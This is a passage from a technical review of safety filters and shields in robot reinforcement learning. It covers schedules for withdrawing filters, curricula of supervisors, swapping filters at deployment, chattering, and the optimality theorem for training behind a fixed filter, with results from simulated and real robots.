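| 0 | 6 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

If every unsafe action is fatal, switching the filter off for one whole episode in ten causes far fewer crashes than switching it off for one decision in ten. It also exposes the policy to complete unfiltered episodes, which it will face after deployment.

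For robots with momentum and a fast control loop, randomly choosing whether to filter each command has the opposite problem, because the policy may learn almost nothing from it. The robots that Gadipudi and colleagues simulated can brake at 6 metres per second squared and receive a new command every 0.05 seconds. If they accelerate as hard as they brake, one unfiltered command changes their speed by only 0.3 metres per second, and the filter can usually correct this at the next step. At p = 0.5, any given five commands in a row have only a 3% chance of all going unfiltered. The policy would rarely reach a dangerous state until p was close to zero, and then it would suddenly reach many.

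The number of unsafe actions that reach the environment depends on how quickly the policy learns. If p falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 1,000 episodes and the policy keeps proposing unsafe actions 30% of the time, 3,000 of them get through. If the share of unsafe proposals falls in proportion to p, the total is 1,000. Carr's agents did much better than either case, with 27 violations.

In a simulator, any of these totals may be acceptable. On real hardware, that depends on whether the system can recover from a violation. Hamilton and colleagues distinguish exceeding a speed limit, which a vehicle may be able to correct, from crashing, which it probably can't. The filter could be withdrawn gradually on a real robot that only loses a little time when it enters a forbidden zone, but not on a drone that would crash.

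Suppose a robot's owner can tolerate ten unsafe actions in 1,000 episodes. At the 30% rate, the filter would have to stay on for more than 99.8% of dangerous decisions, so it could hardly be withdrawn at all. Some methods allow far less risk. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), which keeps its shield and updates it from observations, uses a safety budget of 0.001 for a whole training run in a fixed environment. If every unsafe action caused an accident, a single unfiltered decision with a 30% chance of an unsafe action would carry 300 times the risk that budget allows.

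### A curriculum of supervisors

A developer can move the agent through a series of supervisors instead of switching one filter on and off. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) compare this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels, then with a parent running behind. The child moves to the next stage when the parent sees enough progress.

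The supervisors act on the agent's state instead of correcting its actions. When the agent enters one of a set of trigger states, the supervisor moves it to a safe state. The agent earns nothing for that step, and a separate limit on the number of rescues discourages it from relying on them.

This limit leads to a guarantee similar to SAILR's. Without the supervisor, an agent can fail only by entering a state where the supervisor would have rescued it or one where the supervisor could not have. A developer who accepts failure in 5% of episodes need only require that rescues and failures under supervision together average at most 0.05 per episode. The guarantee applies only to agents that meet the limit, and training may not produce one.

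#### Frozen Lake and Lunar Lander

In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a slippery grid without falling into the water. A soft supervisor puts the agent back where it was one step earlier, while a hard one sends it back to the start. Agents that trained only with the hard supervisor didn't explore enough to reach the goal. Those that trained only with the soft one reached it but stopped improving, because the supervisor let them recover from mistakes that they couldn't recover from on their own. The best curriculum used the soft supervisor until the agent could reach the goal and then switched to the hard one.

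In Lunar Lander, the agent lands a spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground. Both supervisors catch the spacecraft before a crash and stop it. The one called "narrow" makes the task easier to learn but keeps the agent out of many states, while the "wide" one makes learning harder but is closer to the real task. Turchetta and colleagues trained ten agents with each set-up and tested them without a supervisor:

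| Training | Successful landings | Failures in testing | Average failures in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow supervisor only | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide supervisor only | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| Narrow, then wide | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |
| No supervisor | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |

Switching from one supervisor to the other during training reduced failures in testing by at least 7 percentage points compared with using either supervisor alone. The resulting agents were nearly as good as those from ordinary training and had hundreds of times fewer failures during training. The same curriculum also worked for agents with noisy sensors, which failed in 10.5% of tests, compared with 11.8% for similar agents trained without a supervisor.

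These agents always trained under supervision, which is why they rarely failed in training. They learned in a series of protected environments that became more like the real one. For a physical robot, this is much more attractive than Carr's schedule, but the resulting policy still failed about one landing in ten.

The curriculum also requires extra training that the table leaves out. An optimisation algorithm has to train one agent after another to find the best order of supervisors and the best moments to switch between them. In Frozen Lake, this took 30 agents. The extra training makes sense if the developer will reuse the curriculum, for example by finding it in simulation and then applying it to real robots.

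### Schedules that introduce or tighten a shield

A shield that learns what is dangerous from the agent's own experience has little data at the start, which is a reason to introduce it gradually rather than withdraw it. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) does this with its learned shield. Over the first 100 episodes, agents with this schedule consistently earned more reward than agents that had the shield from the beginning.

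*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) makes the shield stricter once training ends, treating any behaviour the agent has not explored as unsafe. During training, that rule would have prevented any exploration. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also keeps its shield, recomputing it every 1,000 episodes from an improved estimate of how the environment behaves.

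These schedules depend on what the shield's model has learned about the environment. A better model makes the shield more accurate, but it gives no reason to expect the policy to act safely without the shield. A schedule for gradually withdrawing the shield should instead depend on what the policy has learned about safety.

### Fixed and triggered schedules

Carr's agents lost their shield after 1,000 episodes whether or not they were ready. A fixed schedule like this is easy to repeat, but the right length differs between tasks and even between training runs of the same task. A triggered schedule lowers p when the policy shows progress. An obvious measure of progress is the share of the policy's proposed actions that the filter has to correct.

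Suppose the developer wants at most 0.1 unsafe actions per episode on average, again with 20 dangerous decisions. The lowest value of p that achieves this depends on how often the policy proposes something unsafe:

| Unsafe proposals | Lowest p |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.983 |
| 10% | 0.95 |
| 3% | 0.83 |
| 0.5% | 0 |

This schedule thus keeps the filter almost fully on while the policy is unsafe, and can remove it once unsafe proposals are rare. But p may stay near 1, because action aliasing can lead the policy to keep proposing unsafe actions while the filter is on, which keeps the intervention rate high. A correction penalty can lower the rate, or the developer can start with a small reduction in p regardless of the rate.

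A low intervention rate can also be misleading. In the task with patrolling robots, Carr's unshielded agents often settled in a corner that the robots couldn't reach and never approached the goal. Such an agent would need no corrections, so the schedule would withdraw its filter before it had learned to deal with the robots. Turchetta and colleagues avoid this by moving to the next stage only when the average return is above one threshold and the rate of rescues, relative to its limit, is below another. However, their rule never returns to an earlier stage. For a fade, it would be safer to let p rise again if violations increase, because the intervention rate is measured mostly in states that the policy reached with the filter's help.

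Setting such thresholds doesn't have to involve training a series of agents. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) uses rules of thumb to adjust how much unsafe behaviour it permits as training proceeds. This takes less computation than optimising a curriculum, although the rules may not suit a new task. Neither Carr nor Turchetta compared a triggered schedule with a fixed one of the same kind, so their experiments don't test whether triggering is better, though it is plausible.

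The difference between intervening less and being withdrawn matters most when the supervisor is a person. A driver who supervises a learning car may take over ten times an hour at first and once a day later. Even then, p is still close to 1, because the driver is watching and would take over if necessary. The decline may show that the policy has improved, or only that the driver has become more tolerant or less attentive. To withdraw the driver gradually, the developer would have to let some mistakes happen that the driver could have prevented, which is unacceptable on a public road. In a simulator, the developer can ignore a random share of the driver's takeovers and record what the car does next.

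## Deploying with a looser, stricter or different filter

A system can also run with a different filter from the one it had in training. A developer may tighten a limit after an accident, loosen one that slows the work too much, or replace a simulator's filter, which uses exact positions, with one that relies on cameras. Many robots get their first filter only after training.

### What a new filter guarantees

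A sound filter keeps the system safe whatever the policy proposes, even if the policy trained with a different filter or none. The system only has to start inside the new filter's safe set, a condition that may fail if an operator switches to a stricter filter in the middle of a run. This guarantee doesn't cover task performance, and Oh and colleagues' theorem about reaching the best return assumes the same filter in training and at deployment.

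A looser filter permits some proposals that the old one corrected, but it may still be sound. The agent at the wall controls its speed directly, and its filter caps that speed at a gain times its distance from the wall. Raising the gain from 1 to 4 per second lets the agent approach four times as fast, but the cap still falls to zero at the wall. The same change would be unsafe for a car that can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. Half a metre from the wall, the car can stop only if it is travelling at 1 metre per second or less, but the new cap allows 2 metres per second.

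Now suppose the new filter's map places the wall 0.15 metres farther away than it is. A policy that always proposes 10 metres per second moves at whatever speed the filter allows:

executed speed = gain × (true distance + 0.15)

When the agent reaches the wall, the true distance is zero, but the cap is still 0.15 metres per second with a gain of 1. With a gain of 4 it is 0.6, which means sixteen times the impact energy. A policy that slows down by itself, proposing 1 per second times the true distance, avoids both crashes:

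| New filter | Policy that always proposes 10 m/s | Policy that slows down by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 4, correct map | never touches the wall | never touches the wall |
| Gain 1, wall mapped 0.15 m too far away | hits the wall at 0.15 m/s | never touches the wall |
| Gain 4, wall mapped 0.15 m too far away | hits the wall at 0.6 m/s | never touches the wall |
| Gain 1, wall mapped 0.15 m too near | stops 0.15 m short | stops 0.15 m short |

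In the last row, the filter corrects even the careful policy at every step, and neither policy could reach a charging point 0.1 metres from the wall. The careful policy also has to measure the distance itself, because it hits the wall too if it uses the same faulty map as the filter.

Both policies follow the same path behind the original filter, so a developer who plans to change the filter should log the actions each policy proposes. Running the logged states and proposals through the new filter shows where it would have acted differently. This check is reliable only up to the first difference in each run, because the run would have followed a different path from there.

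### Changed thresholds

To test a filter swap directly, researchers would train a policy behind one filter, freeze it, run it behind a second filter, and compare it with a policy trained behind the second. The Snake experiments include one such test, with a switch to a stricter filter. An agent trained with a 50% risk threshold did as well behind the 1% shield as agents trained with that shield. None of the studies discussed here includes the same test with a looser filter or a different kind of filter.

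There is better evidence on the effect of varying the filter around a policy that never trained with one. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The reward penalised toppling, but there was no filter during training. They then ran the same policy 50 times with each of several learned filters. One estimates the risk of a failure and hands control to a risk-minimising policy when the estimate exceeds a limit. Another, which they call a latent safety filter, predicts from camera images whether the robot will still be able to avoid a failure.

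| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving the risk limit stopped the robot from finishing most of its attempts and made it hardly any safer. It toppled blocks in 11 runs instead of 14, a difference that could easily be chance. The risk-minimising policy had learned nothing about lifting the green block, so the task stalled whenever that policy took over, which evidently happened much of the time under the lower limit.

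Nakamura and colleagues also tested a latent filter on a real arm picking up an open bag of sweets. They had trained one policy to lift the bag by its closed end, using bags with a hidden seal that kept the sweets in. With unsealed bags, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter had been trained on red Skittles bags. When the researchers replayed a recorded unsafe movement, the filter still prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours, but not from two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. In the M&M's tests, the filter was wrong and the controller itself did nothing to avoid spills.

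### Chattering

Suppose we replace the speed cap at the wall with a filter that switches to a backup controller. The filter lets the agent move freely unless the next step would bring it closer than 0.2 metres to the wall. In that case, the backup controller moves the agent away at 0.5 metres per second for one step. If the policy always proposes moving towards the wall at 0.5 metres per second, the agent alternates between 0.25 and 0.20 metres from the wall, reversing direction ten times a second.

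This behaviour is called chattering: the policy repeatedly proposes actions that the filter blocks, and the executed action jumps between the policy's choice and the filter's correction. Pushing had no downside under the speed cap, but it does with the new filter. If the task rewards being close to the wall, the agent would get more reward by stopping at 0.20 metres than by alternating between 0.20 and 0.25. A policy trained with the new filter could have learned to stop there, but a frozen policy trained without it can't.

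The agent's motion also depends on the filter's rule for handing back control. If the backup kept control until the agent was 0.4 metres away, the agent would reverse direction only every 0.4 seconds, but it would swing across 20 centimetres instead of 5. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists requirements for safe switching, including a rule for returning control without excessive switching.

Chattering is a safety problem as well as a nuisance. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, point out that a predictive filter's guarantee depends on its model's error staying within an assumed limit. Engineers usually estimate that limit from ordinary movements, and the error during rapid reversals may exceed it. The filter's repeated interventions can then cause the system to break a constraint.

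Their remedy changes the filter and leaves the controller alone. The standard predictive filter minimises only the next correction, so it lets the system get very close to the boundary and then corrects it sharply. The new version minimises the corrections over several future steps, so it intervenes earlier and more gently. They tested both on a small drone with a classical, non-learned controller that steered it towards points 1.5 metres to either side of the centre, while the filter allowed only 0.75. Minimising corrections over ten steps cut the drone's oscillation near the boundary from 16.3 centimetres to 3.6 and reduced the largest correction by about a third.

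The number of corrections rose from 76 to 194 of 497 steps, so choosing the filter that intervened less often would have meant choosing the one that caused more chattering. The longer look-ahead also increased computing time by about 60% in simulation, and it requires the filter to query the controller for the actions it would take next, which is impossible when the controller is a person.

In a later drone study, where policies trained without a filter lost return when one was added, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues changed the filter slightly between training and evaluation. Every policy that trained with a filter used a version that minimises only the next correction, but the evaluations used one that minimises the next two. The researchers report that this change reduced chattering for every training method. A policy can thus benefit from a filter it did not train with if the new filter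 is gentler, although the study gives no separate scores for the two versions.

### Filters added to humanoid robots

On a robot with many joints, a correction to one part of the body can disturb the rest. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) adds a CBF filter to trackers, which are policies that make a humanoid follow a reference motion. In one simulated run, the filter kept the robot's torso away from an obstacle, and the tracker responded by bending the robot sharply forward and raising a knee. While the robot was still recovering, its hand came up against a second obstacle, so the filter began correcting the recovery as well.

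The reference motion can also cause chattering. If it passes through an obstacle, the filter holds the hand back, the tracker registers a growing error and pushes forward again. Mohnot and colleagues tested this on a real Unitree G1 robot that had to reach past a basketball. With a tracker called TWIST2, trained without the filter, an operator had to stop 5 of 10 attempts because the robot was thrashing violently. After fine-tuning with the filter, all ten attempts finished, and the share of time the robot spent inside the forbidden zone fell from 47% to 8%. (The zone included a buffer of about 4 centimetres around the ball, so not every violation was a contact.)

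A second tracker, SONIC, worked much better with the unfamiliar filter and needed no emergency stops even without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced its violations only from 7.6% to 5.2% and more than doubled its tracking error. Whether a policy works badly with a new filter therefore depends on both the policy and the filter, so a developer has to test each pair.

In simulation, TWIST2 had to avoid household obstacles, and every policy was tested with the filter on. The policy trained without the filter still violated constraints 23.8% of the time. The filter doesn't prevent every violation in practice, partly because it relaxes its constraints when it can't satisfy them all. Training with the filter and no other change reduced violations only to 19.3% of the time. Also giving the policy a description of the nearest constraint reduced them to 5.0%, and adding penalties and a history of past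 corrections reduced them to 1.7%.

The description contains the distance to the constraint, how fast the robot is approaching it, and which changes of action would move the robot away, all of which the filter already computes. The description has the same meaning for any obstacle, so a policy that receives it might also adapt to a changed limit without retraining. This is untested, because Mohnot and colleagues kept the same filter throughout.

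### Filters added to policies trained by imitation

A policy trained on human demonstrations learns only from the situations they contain, and people normally record them without a filter. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of actions by gradually turning random noise into movements like those in the demonstrations. When a person's hand comes near, a CBF filter pushes the robot sideways into positions that no demonstration contains, and the policy then often fails to return to familiar ones.

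Their alternative, path-consistent filtering, changes how fast the robot moves but not where it goes. The filter turns the policy's action sequence into a path. It repeatedly checks whether the robot could still brake to a stop along that path before a person moving as fast as possible could reach it. If not, the robot brakes, which may make it late but keeps it in familiar positions.

This works only if slowing down doesn't give the policy inputs unlike those it was trained on. Römer and colleagues therefore gave it camera images and joint angles but no speeds. A policy that also received speeds might well respond badly to the same braking.

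On a real arm that sorted blocks while a person took some of them away, the results were:

| Filter | Task completed | Completed without a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0% |
| Path-consistent | 80% | 80% |
| CBF | 43% | not reported |

Switching between the two filters changed the same frozen policy's result by 37 percentage points, and the policy had trained with neither. Path-consistent filtering gave similar results on the object-handover and feeding tasks, with success rates within 3 percentage points of the unfiltered policy's and no violations.

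In simulation, the gap between the filters was even larger, with about 70% success for the path-consistent filter and 4% for the other. The original controller succeeded 91% of the time without a filter. Most of the 21-point loss came from converting the policy's hand movements into joint movements, which the path-consistent filter requires. With the conversion in place and the braking switched off, success was already down to 70%. A comparison that only switches the braking on and off would miss this loss. The method suits obstacles that move away, because the robot waits if something stays on its path. Römer and colleagues leave finding a way around such obstacles to future work.

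### Shields that change while the agent learns

If nobody has a model of the environment, a shield can learn one from the agent's experience. Each update changes the filter slightly, but the agent is still learning and can adapt.

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) builds the shield from a learned state machine that summarises what has happened so far. The shield blocks actions that led to trouble before, including when the agent tries them in situations that look similar. It treats untried actions as safe, because the agent could not explore otherwise. Safety is therefore guaranteed only once the state machine covers everything the real system can do.

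Agents with this shield had fewer training episodes with undesired behaviour in all seven of their test environments. The reduction was 77% in a car-racing game but only 20% in a grid shared with another robot. With the finished controllers, the share of safe episodes rose from 57% to 100% in a taxi task but fell from 80% to 73% in the shared grid. Waga and colleagues think the shield sometimes treated harmless situations as similar to dangerous ones, and so blocked useful exploration.

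*Automata Learning meets Shielding* proposes a stricter final shield. This shield should rarely interfere with a policy that keeps to well-explored routes, because the model has plenty of data about those. In the paper's tests during training, each policy ran with its current shield, so the tests don't measure the effect of switching to the stricter one.

#### Abrupt changes in the environment

A shield can become wrong when the environment changes, even if the shield itself stays the same. *Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a grid with 16 holes. Each action at first moves the robot one square, but the grid then becomes slippery and each action moves it two. A shield that still predicts one square will approve a move that ends in a hole.

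The Fear Field method compares the predicted position with the actual one after every step. If they differ, it widens the forbidden area around each hole by the size of the error, then retrains the model. It removes the extra margin only after 800 correct predictions in a row. Over 50 trials, the average rate of unsafe states was 0.77% with no shield, 0.016% with an ordinary shield and 0.0018% with Fear Field. These averages include long periods when nothing changed, so the risk just after a change was higher.

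The extra caution slowed learning after the change, because the agent had to find a new route. In 2 of the 50 trials, the agent never recovered when the grid stopped being slippery. Both the agent and the shield's model kept learning throughout, so the results don't show how a frozen policy would perform.

Fear Field can't prevent an accident on the first slippery step, because it reacts only to an error that has already happened. It also detects only errors in predicting movement and assumes the positions of the holes are correct. At the wall with the faulty map, the agent would move as predicted until it crashed, so Fear Field would never widen the margin.

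## Training with the filter that will stay in place

Depending on a filter does no harm while the filter is running. If a developer uses the same filter in training and at deployment, the policy never has to act without it, so their combined performance is what matters. Oh and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the best policy with a perfect filter performs as well as the best policy that is safe on its own.

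### The optimality theorem

Many safe reinforcement learning methods limit the expected number of violations, which still permits a rare disaster. Oh and colleagues instead require the probability of ever reaching a failure state to be exactly zero. Of the policies that meet this requirement, the best has the highest expected return.

Let Ω be the largest safe set, in which the agent can be certain to remain forever. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is in Ω. A perfect filter φ is least-restrictive, so it meets two conditions in every state of Ω:

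φ(s, a) is safe for every proposed action a

φ(s, a) = a if a is already safe

Neither condition requires the replacement action to resemble the proposed one or to help with the task, so a filter that switches to a backup controller can also be perfect.

As with shields, an algorithm's convergence guarantee still holds in the filtered environment if φ never changes, training starts in Ω, and the algorithm's usual conditions are met, such as trying every proposal often enough.

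The remaining step is to show that the best policy in this environment matches the best safe policy. Write V(s) for the highest return available from state s behind the filter. It satisfies:

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

As a runs through all possible proposals, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe actions. It is never unsafe, and the policy can obtain any safe action by proposing it. The equation is therefore the same as:

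V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

This is the equation for the best safe policy. Because γ is below 1, it has only one solution, so the best return behind the filter equals the best safe policy's return in every state of Ω. If training gets within ε of the best return behind the filter, the policy and filter together are therefore within ε of the best safe policy's return.

The theorem requires certainty, which limits where it applies. If wind gusts have no maximum strength, a drone may have no action that is certain to be safe. Ω is then empty, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

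### Tests with simulated cars

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. In one, a car earns reward for driving fast around a circle without crossing the surrounding walls. In the other, it has to reach a goal without hitting a wall or any of four pillars.

They compared two filters, both based on a fallback policy learned in advance. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allows the action if the simulated car nearly stops. The value filter uses a neural network's estimate of whether the car can still avoid failure.

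In five training runs per task, the rollout filter allowed no violations. The value filter allowed some, but fewer than occurred with either of two unfiltered methods. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those from the two unfiltered methods. On the circle task, policies trained with the rollout filter learned much faster and reached a clearly higher final return, probably because unfiltered cars spend much of their early training hitting the walls. The drifting-car planner in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* also learned faster with its filter than without it.

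The count of zero violations excludes any that happened while the filter was being trained. The filter's fallback policy trained for 2 million simulated steps, 20 times as many as the goal-reaching policy, and presumably crashed often while learning. A developer can reuse the same filter for any task with the same dynamics and failure states.

### Filters that fall short of perfect

These results don't test whether the policies were optimal, because nobody knows the best safe return in either task. *FAITH* includes a simpler task where it is known. An object moves along a line and can speed up or slow down at a rate of at most 1. It must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest at two points 2 units from the centre, outside the permitted range. The researchers trained PPO behind several filters and tested each policy with its own filter. The last column counts only runs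 from states where safety was possible:

| Filter | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller, no learning | −219.4 | 100% |
| Exact filter | −219.4 | 100% |
| Speed cap, gain 0.5 | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Speed cap, gain 3 | −187.5 | 0% |
| FAITH's learned filter | −220.6 | 100% |
| FAITH's learned filter, a quarter of the safety weight | −208.2 | 0.01% |

With the exact filter, PPO came within 0.03 points of the best safe controller, as the theorem predicts.

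#### Too strict

The speed-cap filters limit the object's speed to the gain times its distance from the edge of the permitted range. One unit from the edge, the object can still stop in time from a speed of about 1.4, but a gain of 0.5 limits its speed to 0.5. The policy therefore approaches the edge more slowly than necessary, and its return is 22 points lower. More training can't recover those points, because the filter blocks the faster approach.

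The earlier example of the agent at the wall has the same problem. With time steps of 0.1 seconds, the agent could safely go from 0.5 metres to 0.1 metres from the wall in a single step at 4 metres per second. With its speed capped at its distance from the wall times 1 per second, the trip takes 16 steps.

A shield that learns from experience can also stay too strict. Suppose the data show only that an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A shield that uses the highest plausible risk will block the action, so the agent can't collect the data that might show the risk to be 10%. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore also considers shields that use the lowest plausible risk, which allow more exploration but are also more dangerous.

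#### Too lenient

With a gain of 3, the filter lets the object move at a speed of 3 when it is one unit from the edge, more than twice the highest speed from which it can stop in time. The policy trained with this filter left the permitted range in every run and earned 32 points more than the best safe controller, because the reward was highest outside the range. Cutting the safety weight in FAITH's own filter to a quarter of its original value had a similar effect. A developer who compared these filters by return alone would choose the least safe one.

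A lenient filter does less damage if the policy has little to gain from unsafe behaviour. In a car-driving task from the same study, the same cut in the safety weight reduced the share of safe runs only from 100% to 95%, and the return did not rise.

#### Changing during training

If the gain at the wall rises from 1 to 2 per second during training, a proposal of 10 metres per second made half a metre from the wall will move the agent at 1 metre per second instead of 0.5. An algorithm that learns from old records of proposed actions then learns partly about the old filter, although records of executed actions remain correct.

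*FAITH* limits this problem by holding the filter fixed during each policy update and training the policy only on fresh data. On the line task, training a new policy behind the finished filter gave almost the same return as training the policy and filter together (−221.1 against −220.6), so changes to the filter during training did little harm there. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* also alternates between the two. It trains the filter in a learned model until the filter passes an evaluation, then trains the policy behind it.

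#### Finite training

A developer can't use a proof of convergence to predict how long training will take. The proofs that Oh and colleagues cite cover tables of action values and idealised actor-critic methods, and they require conditions that a deep network trained for a fixed number of steps may not meet. Kushwaha and Biron's stalled cart-pole runs show how far training can fall short of convergence in practice, even with a filter that never changes.

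The theorem also ignores the choice of replacement action, which affects how much the policy can learn.

### Why a filter added later can cost more

The safe action nearest to the policy's preferred action is not always the best safe action. Suppose an obstacle stands between a robot and its goal, and the policy always steers straight for the goal. A filter that picks the nearest safe action slows the robot until it stops in front of the obstacle and stays there. The best safe choice would have been to steer around the obstacle.

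*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows this in simulation. When a filter corrected the initial controller, the system had resting points on the boundary of the safe set, and some paths ended there instead of at the target. After the controller trained with the filter, the resting points that trapped the system were gone.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that projecting actions onto the safe set generally disrupts Q-learning, although a simple alternative solves this, and that policy-gradient methods need corrections to remain unbiased. The filtered environment of Oh and colleagues avoids one source of trouble by giving each proposed action the value of what actually follows it. Heading for the obstacle then has the low value of being stuck, and steering around it has a higher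 one.

There is also a guarantee for adding a filter to a finished policy, but it is weak. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) gives this bound on the return J:

J(with filter) ≥ J(without filter) − √2 γ A √δ / (1 − γ)²

A is the largest amount by which any single action can change the policy's expected return. The number δ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's action probabilities with and without the filter, in the state where the filter changes them most. With γ = 0.99, A = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 1,400 points. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 100, so the bound is useless. The bound doesn't apply when a filter moves many of a policy's continuous random actions to the same boundary action, because δ is then infinite.

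### Robots that learn to cooperate with their filter

*Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026) extends the theorem to games between two robots. In the main game, four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's touchdown line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a collision, the robot moving faster towards the other is at fault.

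#### The exploitability theorem

A policy's exploitability is the difference between the result perfect play would guarantee and the policy's result against the opponent best able to beat it. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own policy, exploitability is zero.

The theorem shows that if both robots have perfect filters that keep them safe whatever the opponent does, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game among safe policies. To see why, suppose one robot could gain in the original game by switching to a different safe policy. Its filter would leave that policy's actions unchanged, so the robot would gain just as much by switching in the filtered game, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

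The result covers only opponents that play safely themselves. A reckless opponent could still exploit the policy, though not make it unsafe.

#### Results in simulation

The researchers first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to cause failures, then trained the task policies behind it. They compared these policies with four other kinds, trained without the filter but with other safety measures. They also tested those four with the filter added after training. In a second game, one robot attacks and the other defends. The arrows show the change when the filter was added:

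| Training | Wins, main game | Safe games, main game | Wins, attack and defence | Safe games, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% → 51.3% | 84.2% → 87.6% | 68.1% → 46.0% | 69.7% → 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 52.8% → 53.5% | 75.9% → 89.2% | 51.4% → 41.6% | 68.9% → 76.6% |
| Limit on expected violations | 37.6% → 40.5% | 65.3% → 84.3% | 22.3% → 30.6% | 46.9% → 71.4% |
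| Limit with adaptive penalty | 37.2% → 44.6% | 69.1% → 91.5% | 63.0% → 49.5% | 67.6% → 75.7% |

In the main game, adding the filter made every policy safer but changed the win rates by no more than 7.4 points. The researchers explain that these policies had not learned to cooperate with the filter and kept proposing actions that it had to override. In the attack-and-defence game, adding the filter lowered the win rate of the strongest of the four policies by 22 points and did not make that policy safer.

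Policies trained with the filter developed feints and sudden turns noticeably earlier than the others. The researchers think this is because the filter braked or steadied the robot near danger, so the policies could explore tactics instead of learning safety through repeated failures.

These policies were also the hardest to exploit. The strongest opponent in the tournament had a win rate against them 11 percentage points above its loss rate, compared with 54 to 75 points against the other kinds. These figures are lower bounds on how exploitable the policies are, since an opponent trained to beat one policy might do better. In the main game, one match in ten still included a violation despite the learned filter.

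#### Trials against a person

The team then tested the attack-and-defence policies on a real robot against a human opponent, with ten trials per role. When attacking, the filtered robot scored in seven trials and stayed safe in eight. When defending, it held out until the time limit in seven and stayed safe in nine. The best of the other policies scored in five trials and held out in six, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The other policies also ran without a filter, so these trials don't separate the benefit of training with a filter from the benefit of having one at deployment.

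### FAITH and the gap between proof and practice

*FAITH* (October 2026) restates the result of Oh and colleagues for systems without randomness. Its lemma shows that, from any state where safety is possible, the best policy behind a perfect filter earns as much reward as the best safe policy. The paper cautions that the lemma is "not a guarantee for the deployed controller", because its learned filter only approximates a perfect one.

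The filter relies on a safety critic, H(s, a), which estimates the worst harm that will follow if the robot takes action a and then acts as safely as it can. Positive values mean a violation. A second network learns to output a corrected action a′ that minimises:

‖a′ − a‖² + λ max(0, H(s, a′) + δ)

The first term keeps the correction small, and the second penalises actions that the critic predicts are unsafe, with a safety margin δ. The weight λ grows during training. If no action is safe, a case that the definition of a perfect filter doesn't cover, the second term steers the robot towards the action with the least predicted harm.

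The researchers tested the method on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to keep clear of areas where people might be. When walking, the humanoid stayed safe in 99.95% of 4,096 runs (all but 2) and earned 97% of the return of a policy trained and tested without a filter. That unfiltered policy stayed safe in 80.4% of runs. A simple filter that capped speed did almost as well as the method, with 99.71% safe runs (all but 12) and nearly the same return.

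In a harder task, each run began with a push to the robot. FAITH kept the robot safe in 85.5% of runs, compared with 84.5% for the best speed cap and 21.5% with no filter. The small difference between FAITH and the speed cap may be due to chance. FAITH's return was about 30% lower than the speed cap's because the robot had learned to fall away from people when it couldn't both keep its balance and stay clear of them. Falling didn't count as unsafe. The team also showed this behaviour on a real humanoid, but reported no success rates.

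The best evidence for training with the filter comes from an experiment in which the policy trained without the filter's corrections but ran with the filter afterwards. Compared with the full method, its return in the car-driving task fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 98.4%. On the line task, the return fell from −220.6 to −230.5 and the share of safe runs from 100% to 97.5%. The filter also learned from different data in these runs, so it may have been slightly worse.

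### Learning with and without run time assurance

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that decide both what to do and how long to wait before the next update. Longer intervals reduce communication and computing but leave the system uncorrected for longer. The controllers can wait up to 0.4 seconds when balancing a pendulum and up to 0.32 seconds in the other tasks.

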